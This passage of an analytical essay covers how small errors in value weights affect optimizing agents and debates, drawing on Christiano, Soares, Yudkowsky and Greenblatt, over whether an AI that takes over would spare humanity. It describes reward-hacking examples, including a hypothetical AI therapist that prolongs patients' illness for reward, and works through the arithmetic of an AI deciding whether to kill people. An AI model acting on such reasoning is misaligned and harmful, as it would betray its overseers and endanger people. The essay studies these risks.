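A larger range doesn't always mean people lose a larger share of what they could have had. If the agent on the straight line had a million times the resources, it would lose 50 million points instead of 50, but that would still be just under 5 per cent of the best total. Uneven growth is worse, as with the earlier agent whose weight on B was 50 instead of 5,000, and which switched to A after a discovery made A a thousand times easier to produce. Before the discovery, it chose correctly, so the limit on its loss was zero. Afterwards, its choice and the best one differ by 1,000 units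 of B, so the limit rises to 4.95 million points, compared with an actual loss of 4 million.

An error can also give weight to something that deserves none. Suppose people care only about A, and the agent correctly gives one point to each unit of A but also gives a millionth of a point to each unit of a worthless by-product. Its resources can make either 1,000 units of A or a trillion units of the by-product. The by-product would score a million points and A only 1,000, so the agent makes no A, and people get nothing they value.

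Researchers who learn weights from people's choices have reason to check both the weights and the decisions that follow from them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports the total error in the learned weights separately from the loss those weights cause. It measures the average loss relative to the average gap between the best and worst options, and the worst loss relative to the largest such gap. The worst loss matters more for an optimizer that seeks out extreme options, because the average can be low even when rare mistakes cause very large losses.

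### A small reward in the wrong place

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which a small misplaced reward determines an agent's behaviour. The agent moves among three states: a common state, a stepping stone and a goal. At every step it can try to move or stay put. From the common state, an attempt to move succeeds with a small probability, ε. From the stepping stone, the agent can move straight to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state.

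The true reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 on the stepping stone and a large number, M, at the goal. Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. The best plan is to keep moving. The agent then spends about 98 per cent of its time in the common state and 1 per cent in each of the others, for an average reward of about 9.8 per step.

Suppose the agent's reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone M/20, or 50. The agent then earns about 10.3 per step under this reward if it keeps moving, and 50 per step if it stays on the stepping stone. So it stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

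A much smaller error would also have kept the agent on the stepping stone. The agent stays there whenever the stepping stone's reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 9.9, or less than 1 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal. If ε were 0.001, a reward of 1 would be enough.

This is a weighted sum in which the amounts are shares of the agent's time and the weights are the rewards. The goal can take up at most about 1 per cent of the agent's time, while the stepping stone can take up all of it, so a reward of 50 for the stepping stone can outweigh a reward of 1,000 for the goal. The agent never goes to the goal, even though the goal keeps its full, correct weight throughout. A value can therefore get nothing even when its own weight is right, because some other weight is too high.

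Marklund and colleagues argue that common ways of learning rewards from people's choices could produce this kind of error. In one of their examples, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A standard learning method assumes that choices reflect only the rewards people get along the way, so it credits the vegetables themselves with the benefits Alice expects later.

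In the three-state example, a person who understood the situation would be delighted to see the agent on the stepping stone, because the goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people's choices reflect such expectations, the standard method can learn each state's long-run value instead of its reward. The agent then gets stuck on the stepping stone. Mixing even a little long-run value into the reward can have this effect. With M at 1,000 and ε at 0.01, a mixture of 98 per cent true reward and 2 per cent long-run value gives the stepping stone a reward of about 18.6, well above the 9.9 needed to trap the agent.

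They expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the steps toward them are easy to repeat but have little reward of their own. An agent in an Atari game, for instance, stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded in training when a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeatedly prompting short periods of resistance and never building up to longer ones. A responsible developer would notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

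The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and long-run value, though they expect people's hopes for the future to influence those rewards heavily. How often this leads to serious failures depends on how closely real tasks resemble the example, which is an empirical question.

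## Fragility-of-value examples read as errors of weight

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that carry over human morals reliably and in detail. The essay describes three minds, each of which has almost all human values but lacks one.

One mind lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it replays a single highly optimized experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. The third values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible.

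The essay claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though it doesn't claim this of every value. But each of these minds lacks a value entirely, so the examples don't show what would happen if a mind gave that value a low weight.

The claim often comes with a comparison to a telephone number. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argues that getting an AI's goals 90 per cent right doesn't give us 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to him. The community site LessWrong uses the same comparison in its definition of fragility, which is about losing part of the rules that make up our values.

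A wrong weight rarely behaves like a wrong digit in a phone number, where dialling 6 instead of 7 is no better than dialling 2. When exchange rates are constant, a weight just below a threshold has the same effect as a zero weight, and any weight above the threshold has the same effect as the correct one. On a smoothly curved frontier, a small error in the weight hardly affects the outcome.

### Boredom at a low setting

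MIRI describes boredom as a value that can be too weak as well as missing. In its example, an alien species shares almost all human values but has a much lower setting for boredom, and it might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. Whether a low setting would lead to this depends on how boredom enters the score.

*In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2009, explains what the value involves. People don't mind repeating low-level activities such as breathing, or very general ones such as thinking, but they want steady novelty at the levels in between. Roughly, an experience is new if people can still learn something from it. They want this novelty for its own sake. An agent without this value explores only while it expects to find something better, and then repeats the best option it has found.

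Suppose an agent can choose from 100 experiences, worth 100 points, 99 points and so on down to 1. It can have the same experience as often as it likes. An agent without boredom adds up the points, so it always picks the best experience.

One way to add boredom is to give the agent a bonus the first time it has each experience. If the bonus is half a point, the agent never tries the second-best experience, because it would lose a point and gain only half a point. With a bonus of 10.5 points, it tries the next ten experiences once each and then returns to the best one forever. Even with a bonus of 1,000 points, it only tries everything once.

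Another way is to make repetition reduce value. Suppose each repeat of an experience is worth a millionth less than the time before. This boredom is extremely weak, but after about 10,050 repeats the best experience is worth less than the second-best, and the agent starts to alternate. The table shows how often each agent chooses the best experience.

| Agent | 1,000 choices | 1 million choices | 1 billion choices |
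|---|---|---|---|
| No boredom | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus of 10.5 | 99% | 99.999% | 99.999999% |
| Bonus of 1,000 | 90.1% | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| Repeats lose a millionth | 100% | 14% | 1.1% |

Even with the bonuses, the agent ends up repeating the best experience forever, because there are only 100 bonuses to collect, while the best experience adds 100 points every time. If the supply of excellent new experiences were unlimited, a large enough bonus would keep the agent trying new ones. Giving the bonus whenever an experience differs from the previous one wouldn't help much, because the agent would then alternate forever between the best two.

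The agent in the last row behaves as if it had no boredom when it has few choices to make, but spreads its choices widely when it has many. Suppose that, for people, each repeat of an experience is worth half as much as the time before. Repeating the best experience forever is worth 200 points to them, and having all 100 experiences many times is worth 10,100. With 1,000 choices, the weakly bored agent achieves about 2 per cent of the best possible total for people. With a million it achieves 26 per cent, and with a billion practically all, although its boredom is hundreds of thousands of times too weak. The agent with the bonus of 1,000 never exceeds 51 per cent.

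The boredom example therefore supports treating a low weight on variety like a zero weight if variety is a bonus added to a plain sum. If repetition itself reduces value, the example supports only the claim about leaving variety out entirely, at least at vast scale.

The pixel colours in the aliens' experience illustrate an error in how a value is defined rather than in its weight. *In Praise of Boredom* distinguishes aliens with no preference for novelty from aliens who define sameness more narrowly than we do, so that a new shade of pixel makes an experience new. A single pixel on an ordinary screen can show about 16.7 million colours, so an agent with this definition could have the best experience 16.7 million times without repeating itself, even if it gave boredom more weight.

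Boredom can also be too strong. The essay imagines aliens who see one day of one human life and have no interest in seeing any more of us. Their civilization would seem chaotic to us because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it.

### Felt discoveries and real ones

In the discovery example, faking the feeling of discovery probably takes far fewer resources than making a real one. Suppose the feeling alone takes one unit of resources, while a real discovery takes 1,000 units and brings the same feeling. The agent gives each feeling 1 point and each real discovery another w points. A unit spent on feelings then adds 1 point, and a unit spent on real discoveries adds (1 + w)/1,000. These are equal when w is 999, so that is the threshold weight.

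Suppose a real discovery takes 1,000 units of resources and the feeling of discovery alone takes one. An agent that values a real discovery 500 times as much as the feeling will still produce only feelings. If the right weight is 10,000, the agent should use a million units to make 1,000 real discoveries, worth about 10 million points. It instead produces a million feelings, worth 1 million points, and loses 90 per cent of the possible value, the same loss as with a weight of zero. Reducing the value of feelings that come without a real discovery would prevent this only if the reduction were more than 99.9 per cent.

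This is the clearest of the three cases for treating a low weight as omission, because even a weight that sounds high can be too low when the feeling of discovery takes far fewer resources to produce than a real discovery. This assumes that the millionth feeling is worth as much as the first. If the value of feelings levelled off and the value of real discoveries didn't, even a low weight on real discoveries would eventually lead to many of them.

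In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, accept a future of endlessly repeated best experiences, or of optimal experiences inside a machine. If they still accepted this after careful thought, the right weight on novelty or contact with reality would be low by their standards and high by Yudkowsky's.

### Consciousness as a good or a condition

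If consciousness is one good among others, a universe of discoveries that nobody experiences would be worse than one with minds in it, but still worth something. An agent that gave consciousness too little weight might produce no conscious experience, and people would lose only that part of the value.

*Value is Fragile* seems to treat consciousness differently, since it says that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be". On this view, nothing else has worth without consciousness. If we measure each good on a scale that starts at zero, we can represent this by multiplying the amounts instead of adding them.

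Suppose a civilization has 1,000 units of a resource, and each unit can produce one discovery or support one conscious mind. Every mind can enjoy every discovery, so the value is the number of discoveries times the number of minds. The best choice is 500 of each, worth 250,000.

Giving consciousness a low weight in this product doesn't change the agent's choice. Multiplying the number of minds by a millionth also multiplies every option's score by a millionth, so 500 of each is still best. The split depends instead on the exponent p in discoveries × minds^p, which gives the minds a share p/(1 + p) of the resources. The right exponent here is 1, which gives them half.

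| Exponent on minds | Minds | Discoveries | Value to people | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 667 | 222,000 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 909 | 82,600 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 990 | 9,800 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The agent with an exponent of 0.01 loses almost everything, but the loss grows gradually as the exponent falls, and only an exponent of exactly zero eliminates the minds. An agent that adds when it should multiply does much worse, like the earlier agent that filled a boat with food and no water. If this agent puts any weight below 1 on minds, it produces 1,000 discoveries and no minds.

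If consciousness is a condition for anything to have value, the consciousness example shows that omitting it can destroy all value. The example supports the same conclusion about giving consciousness a low weight only if the agent wrongly treats it as an optional extra.

### How wrong is slightly wrong

Carlsmith describes value fragility as the idea that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless or horrible outcomes. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has found is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it.

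According to this argument, two similar utility functions may agree fairly well on a limited set of familiar options but stop agreeing on the much larger set that extreme optimization searches. Scoring best under the slightly wrong function is then no evidence of an option's true value, so we should expect the best-scoring option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

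Carlsmith doesn't consider this airtight, because it needs a better account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The last step also works much better for an omitted value than for one given too little weight. The gardener who gives flowers too little weight ends up with 500 kilograms of tomatoes, which is far from a random use of a greenhouse. If the worth of each value is simply added together, people lose the neglected value and keep the rest. They lose everything only if the neglected value accounted for nearly all the worth or the others depend on it.

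The paperclip maximizer doesn't show what slight errors would do either, because it lacks every human value. Even a lazy paperclip maximizer would produce little that people want. Yudkowsky's minds are much closer to us, but Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's point that they are "slightly different" only in very specific ways. Someone who writes down a list of values may forget one entirely, whereas a system that learns values from many examples might be more likely to pick up all of them with some distortion. We can learn little from the three minds about how bad that distortion would be.

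Yudkowsky also makes a more general claim, quoted by Carlsmith, that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall rapidly. But the effect of a mutation depends on what the byte encodes. If a byte stores a weight of 5, flipping one of its bits could change the weight to 4 or to 133. If the byte is part of an instruction, the same flip might replace addition with multiplication or change what counts as happiness.

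Fragility is how sensitive the outcome is to a change in values, so whether value is fragile depends on the change and on the process that turns values into outcomes. Deleting boredom, weakening it and narrowing the definition of sameness have different effects, and each effect depends on how the agent chooses and whether anyone can correct the agent.

MIRI expects some changes to matter little. Suppose two projects build AI systems that work out what people would want after careful reflection, instead of following a list of goals. If both succeed, MIRI thinks we could hope for results of about equal value, even if one project's researchers are 20 per cent kinder.

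### Doubts about extreme optimization

Differences between people's values give us another way to test the argument. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems mostly agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but recommend very different outcomes when taken to extremes. Alexander jokes that utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

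If any small difference in values were disastrous under extreme optimization, most people would be paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer would if they controlled the future. If differences between humans are less destructive than the argument implies, some differences between people and AI systems may be too.

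Carlsmith also argues that much of the danger in these examples comes from assuming an agent that becomes a dictator and then optimizes the universe as hard as it can. People have never shared a utility function, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep any one of them from becoming that dictator. This is only partly reassuring, since AI might upset the balance of power, and a balance among many AI systems wouldn't help people much if none of the systems gave any weight to anything people value.

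In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that developers don't have to build systems that optimize long-term goals extremely hard. An AI with strange motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

Milder optimization would help neglected values, but it wouldn't necessarily make a tiny weight better than none. Suppose the gardener picks at random among the greenhouse plans that score within 10 per cent of the best. At the usual weight of a tenth of a point per flower, up to a sixth of the space can go to flowers, and the gardener grows 167 flowers on average. At a weight of zero, up to a tenth of the space can go to flowers, and the average is 100. A weight of one billionth gives the same average to within a tiny fraction of a flower. At that weight, nearly all the improvement over the best-scoring plan, which has no flowers, comes from the gardener's tolerance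 for lower-scoring plans.

### Single flaws in an otherwise good future

Forethought makes a broader case for fragility that doesn't assume an AI takeover. It imagines a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction. It argues that one flaw could still make this future less than half as good as the best one humanity could realistically achieve, on a scale where extinction counts as zero.

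Forethought's examples mix several kinds of error. Forethought doesn't claim to know which moral views are right, so each example is a flaw only under some moral views.

| Flaw | Kind of error | Would a low weight act like omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Society bans the most valuable goods | Missing | Not tested, because the ban removes the goods whatever their weight |
| Society treats conscious digital minds as ordinary software | Missing | Yes, if treating them well costs more than the weight justifies |
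| Suffering counts for too little | Misweighted | Yes, if preventing it costs more than the weight justifies |
| The far future counts for too little | Misweighted | Yes, if using resources now scores higher |
| Nearly all lives are identical | Misweighted | Only if extra copies keep their full value |
| Happy, free people are all clones | Multiplicative | No, if decision-makers also multiply |

A low weight can do a lot of damage when the neglected value is the absence of something bad, such as suffering. Suppose a civilization has a billion happy lives and a million lives of suffering, and preventing one life of suffering means giving up five happy ones. If decision-makers weigh one life of suffering equally against one happy life, they won't prevent any suffering, just as if they didn't care about it at all. If the right ratio is 10,000 to one, their world is worth minus 9 billion happy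 lives. Preventing all the suffering would have made it worth 995 million.

A seemingly small error in the discount rate can give future value a tiny weight. Forethought worries that future generations may use resources quickly when slower use would achieve more. Suppose a resource can produce either one unit of value now or 1,000 units in 1,000 years, and the right discount rate is zero. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the 1,000 future units count for only about 0.05 units today, so people use the resource now and lose 99.9 per cent of its value. Any rate above about 0.7 per cent gives the same result.

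The example of identical lives is the boredom problem with lives in place of experiences. Moral views disagree about whether such repetition is a problem. Forethought points out that if value keeps rising in proportion to resources, some arrangement of those resources must produce the most value per unit, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be a brief moment of bliss on a tiny computer or a whole planet with a long and varied history. This view makes a goal of the endless repetition that *Value is Fragile* describes as a disaster.

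Forethought suggests that one flaw can undo so much because the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In its toy model, each of several independent factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product of five factors averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent scores about 0.48.

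If four factors are a perfect 1 and the fifth is 0.1, their product is 0.1, while their average is 0.82. As with the telephone number, getting most things right isn't enough. But unlike a wrong digit, a low factor can improve gradually, and raising the fifth factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the value of the whole future.

The model describes how good futures are, not how anyone chooses among them. An agent that multiplied the factors, as the model does, would have a strong reason to raise the lowest one, even if the agent's exponent on that factor were somewhat too small. An agent that added the factors might instead let that one fall to zero for a slight gain in another.

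## Would a slight concern for humans protect them?

Suppose a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, takes control of the solar system. It mostly wants something unrelated to people, but it cares very slightly about those already alive. AI researchers have argued for several years about whether it would leave them enough to live on. They disagree about what such an AI would want. They often also disagree, usually without saying so, about how much of its resources the AI would spend on a value with a small weight.

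*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) starts with an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It could use the energy in Earth's living things and also surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would leave Earth to freeze. It would have no reason to do only one. It might also worry that people who had built one superintelligence would build a rival. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them.

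Soares discusses an AI that cares slightly about humans only at the end of the post. He thinks that making an AI care even that much, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

### What Earth's sunlight is worth

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues against people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. A Dyson sphere with a hole that let sunlight reach Earth would lose about 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

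This figure is easy to check. Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of sunlight of area πr². At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth intercepts a fraction r²/(4d²) of it. With a radius of 6,371 kilometres and a distance of 149.6 million kilometres, that is 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which is the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault would say no. Even if he bought random things for $77 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy than that. Yudkowsky adds that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on his wanting to.

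The comparison with Arnault involves a goal he doesn't have, so it shows that needing few resources won't protect people from an indifferent AI. It doesn't show what an AI with a tiny concern for people would do. Yudkowsky's arithmetic suggests that such an AI wouldn't need a large solar system to be generous. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

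People couldn't rely on paying for their sunlight either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs and buns saves one country an hour of work and the other five hours. But this result assumes that both countries survive and keep what they have. A superintelligence would gain more by taking Earth's sunlight than by trading for what people make with it, unless people could use that sunlight to make more of what the superintelligence wants than it could make itself.

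### Christiano's case

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* and asked for numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. In his view, sparing people would set the AI back mainly because very fast industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate, so the AI would have to slow down a little to keep the planet livable. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison, and thought a powerful AI could guard against human attacks with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

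If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against people will matter more than the resources. Christiano therefore thinks the main question is whether such a preference exists. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods hardly anyone believes in and treating fictional characters well.

The two continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, where Christiano estimated that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. An AI a million times less kind would still spend a trillionth.

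Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, but mostly for reasons other than indifference. AI systems at war with one another might be unable to accept a delay of even a few days. A fairly weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or find that killing them was the only way to be sure of winning. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

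### A billionth of what?

Christiano treats several measures of an agent's kindness as roughly interchangeable. One is how much of its resources it would spend helping weak agents, and another is how heavily it weighs this preference against its others. He also suggests thinking of the agent as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind.

These can lead to completely different outcomes. Suppose an AI must divide the Sun's output between people and its main goal, and using all of it for the main goal is worth 1 point. Taking Earth's sunlight is then worth 0.45 billionths of a point. The table shows what happens if the AI's concern for people is "one billionth" in each of three senses.

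| What the billionth measures | Value of leaving Earth its sunlight (billionths of a point) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The share of sunlight set aside for people | Not needed | People get 2.2 times the sunlight Earth gets now |
| The value of people's survival as a whole, in points | 1 | The AI leaves Earth its sunlight |
| The value of a unit of sunlight used by people, relative to the same unit used for the main goal | 0.00000000045 | The AI takes all the sunlight |

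If the AI divides its resources in proportion to its weights, a weight of a billionth on humans is plenty. An AI would do this if the returns to each of its goals were logarithmic, or if it worked like an economy in which each small agent had its own budget. With a weight of a trillionth, humans would get only about 0.2 per cent of Earth's sunlight, but that is hundreds of times the energy that 8 billion human bodies use.

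If the AI adds everything up at constant rates and applies its one-billionth weight on humans to each unit of sunlight, people get nothing, because that weight is only a billionth of the threshold.

An AI that adds up value at constant rates can still spare people if it values their survival as a whole. Their number is fixed and they need limited resources, so the AI only has to compare two small sums. This is probably the best version of Christiano's case, because it doesn't depend on how the AI's other goals behave at vast scale. It only requires that the AI value the survival of people who already exist more than what it would gain by killing them.

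Soares usually reasons as though each unit of resources goes to its best use. He told Christiano that he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish eventually learn the meaning of friendship. He thinks an agent can easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on something if a better option is close by. So an AI that values human-like minds might get more of what it values by building new ones than by keeping us.

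Christiano's examples come from people, who spread their spending over many goals, partly because each goal has diminishing returns. An AI with a billion equally weighted preferences and constant returns would instead put all its resources into whichever preference yielded the most points per unit.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on this difference. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect an AI to have only parts of human values, rather than all of them at a low weight. They accept that a low weight on all of them could eventually matter, once the AI had satisfied its other values. Even if an AI spent a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want," they don't expect this to turn out well, because they doubt the AI would understand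 those words as people do.

### The cost of waiting

An AI that keeps people alive may lose less from giving up sunlight than from delaying its industrial growth. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), agrees with Christiano that the delay is the main loss. He expects it to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only about a trillionth.

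A delay affects everything the AI will ever reach, so whether the AI would accept one depends on how it weighs a fixed number of people against an enormous future. A reader of Greenblatt's notes offers an example in which each person and each star always counts for the same number of points. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for giving a star to people, and gains 1,000 for keeping the star for its own use. This AI never gives people a star, but it would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion of them, as many as it gains from using 8 million stars.

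Whether the AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone depends on how many stars it can reach. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are reachable. At about 100 billion stars each, that makes 2 × 10²¹ stars.

| What the AI gives up to spare people | Loss in points | Does it spare them? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 0.00000045 | Yes |
| A million stars | 1 billion | Yes |
| A trillionth of all reachable stars | 2 trillion | No |
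| A billionth of all reachable stars | 2 quadrillion | No |

The AI in this example would readily leave Earth its sunlight, but it would kill everyone to avoid losing a trillionth of the stars it could reach. It would give up a billionth of them only if each person mattered to it at least as much as 250 stars. If it could reach only one galaxy, a billionth would be 100 stars, and it would easily give those up to spare people.

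If an AI divides its resources among its values in proportion to their weights, people are better off when it has more resources. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, far more than anyone needs to keep Earth as it is. Christiano's claim that killing people gains the AI very little is about the fraction gained, but an AI that adds up value at constant rates cares about the amount. The fraction and the amount lead to the same choice only if the value the AI puts on people's survival grows along with everything else it could have.

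Greenblatt lists other reasons a small concern might not be enough, including that an AI might be impatient. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, it loses about 0.08 per cent of all future value by waiting a month, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. The loss would be less than a billionth only if the discount rate were below about one part in 80 million a year. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and more reason to make deals with people.

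Competition could have a similar effect. If several AIs were racing for resources and couldn't agree to slow down, one that waited might lose much of its share to the others. An AI might also care slightly about people but never get round to helping them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but plausible, because people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that would take few resources but are unrelated to their other activities.

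### Would an AI care at all?

Even a generous rule for dividing resources gives people nothing if the AI's concern for them is exactly zero. Christiano's main evidence that it might not be zero is that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, care a little about weaker creatures. That concern evolved without anyone aiming for it. AI systems learn by imitating people, and their training rewards them for acting kindly, so he sees no good reason to be confident that they will be a million times less kind than we are.

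He also argues that an AI with many messy preferences is more likely to have at least one that is kind. Suppose an AI has a million preferences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a concern for weak creatures. The chance that it has at least one such concern is then about 63 per cent. If the preferences are closely related, the chance could be much lower.

This argument helps people only if a kind preference can get resources without beating all the others. If an AI divides resources by weight, each of a million preferences can get a little. But if it adds up the value of satisfying them at constant rates, every extra preference is another candidate for the best use of Earth's matter and energy. Such a variety can also include preferences that people wouldn't welcome. In a note to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out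 that an AI that picked up preferences from every concept it encountered would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless something favoured the concepts that people like.

They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences this way in any case. They suspect that the human habit of caring a little about almost anything is a quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. They also warn against treating alignment as a single scale on which an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time must be 95 per cent nice. They mostly wouldn't expect concern for people to survive once an AI began to reflect on its values and modify itself.

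As Christiano understands Yudkowsky's position, human kindness depended on many accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate causes each added some kindness, other minds would probably have some of those causes, or different ones with the same effect. He worries more that evolution shaped us while we were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness were a serious disadvantage in training, enough training would remove it.

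The reader who gave the example with the stars is more doubtful, and puts the chance that the AI would care about people directly at about 1 per cent. If developers knew how to make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence, they could probably have prevented the takeover, so a takeover is evidence that alignment went badly. Christiano's evidence and his argument from variety don't remove this reason for doubt.

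This argument alone doesn't seem to support a figure that low, because giving an AI a slight concern for people takes less precision than making it safe to put in charge. An AI could want the galaxies for itself and still prefer not to kill anyone. But the argument does make it unwise to assume that an AI that seized power would be as considerate as the ones people use now.

### Would it want what people want?

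Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He doesn't expect this to save us, because an AI might prefer an improved imitation. People who set out to preserve nature might also decide to remove the suffering of wild animals, and the result could be very different from the original. If an AI did the same to us, Soares would count it as killing us and building something else.

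The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples of the many ways an AI could care about people a little. It could grant every human wish within a small energy budget, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It could keep people apart so that they couldn't hurt each other, and let them ruin their lives with careless wishes. It could hold humanity to the moral standards of the 2020s forever. It could decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and say they expect something stranger.

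Christiano replied to Soares that ordinary kindness doesn't need such a precise target. Someone who wants to help other creatures but finds that they hate the help will usually try something else. People often respect others' preferences by leaving them alone, and an AI could do this without a complete theory of what humans would want if they were wiser. It would only have to avoid doing things to people that they consider as bad as death.

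This is a good answer to some of the examples, including the one in which an AI replaces people with imitations that they would hate to become. It is weaker against cases where people agree to each step but reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Soares especially worries about these cases. He thinks it would be easy to ruin a species by giving it power before it had the wisdom to use it, and notes that plenty of teenagers have terrible philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they could.

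An AI that only wanted not to kill anyone would avoid most of these problems, but it might not do much else for people. Greenblatt points out that a very weak motive might lead it to boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues, however, that a superintelligence that decides to preserve humanity's future at all could in principle do so as well as the allotted resources allow. That seems right about the AI's abilities, but we can't infer from a small budget how it would choose to use them.

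The exchange moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that a random misaligned AI might keep existing people alive and warp them in ways it preferred, instead of killing them. He also granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, those alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

### Other slight preferences about people

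An AI that cares slightly about what people want may also have slight preferences about what people should be like. Christiano's own reasoning makes these preferences important, because if resources hardly matter to the decision, a preference worth a few billionths can lead the AI to doom people as easily as to save them.

Suppose an AI values leaving people as they are at 2 billionths of a point and turning them into something it likes better at 3 billionths, and each option uses resources worth half a billionth. If the AI can do only one, it changes them. If it would be just as happy with new beings of the preferred kind, it can leave people alone and make the new beings elsewhere, for a total gain of 4 billionths after subtracting the resources used. Vast resources therefore protect people from the second preference only if the AI can satisfy it without changing the people who already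 exist.

An AI that wanted a giant data centre could build it around another star, but an AI that wanted one on Earth would have to choose between building it and leaving people where they are. It might still move them elsewhere if it cared about them enough to take the trouble.

A slight concern for humans might also fail to protect them under pressure. In the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, one commenter objects that an AI could inherit a little human kindness and still be like anyone from Buddha to Stalin. The commenter asks how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. Most people who are kind to dogs would do it if the threat to their children were great enough, and an AI fighting for control might be in a similar position with humans.

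Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, but that the chance is not negligible. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with odd preferences about them. He expects that most AIs, on reflection, would come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. But a concern for keeping those people alive is just as specific, so this argument also counts somewhat against the slight kindness that would save them.

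### How the estimates differ

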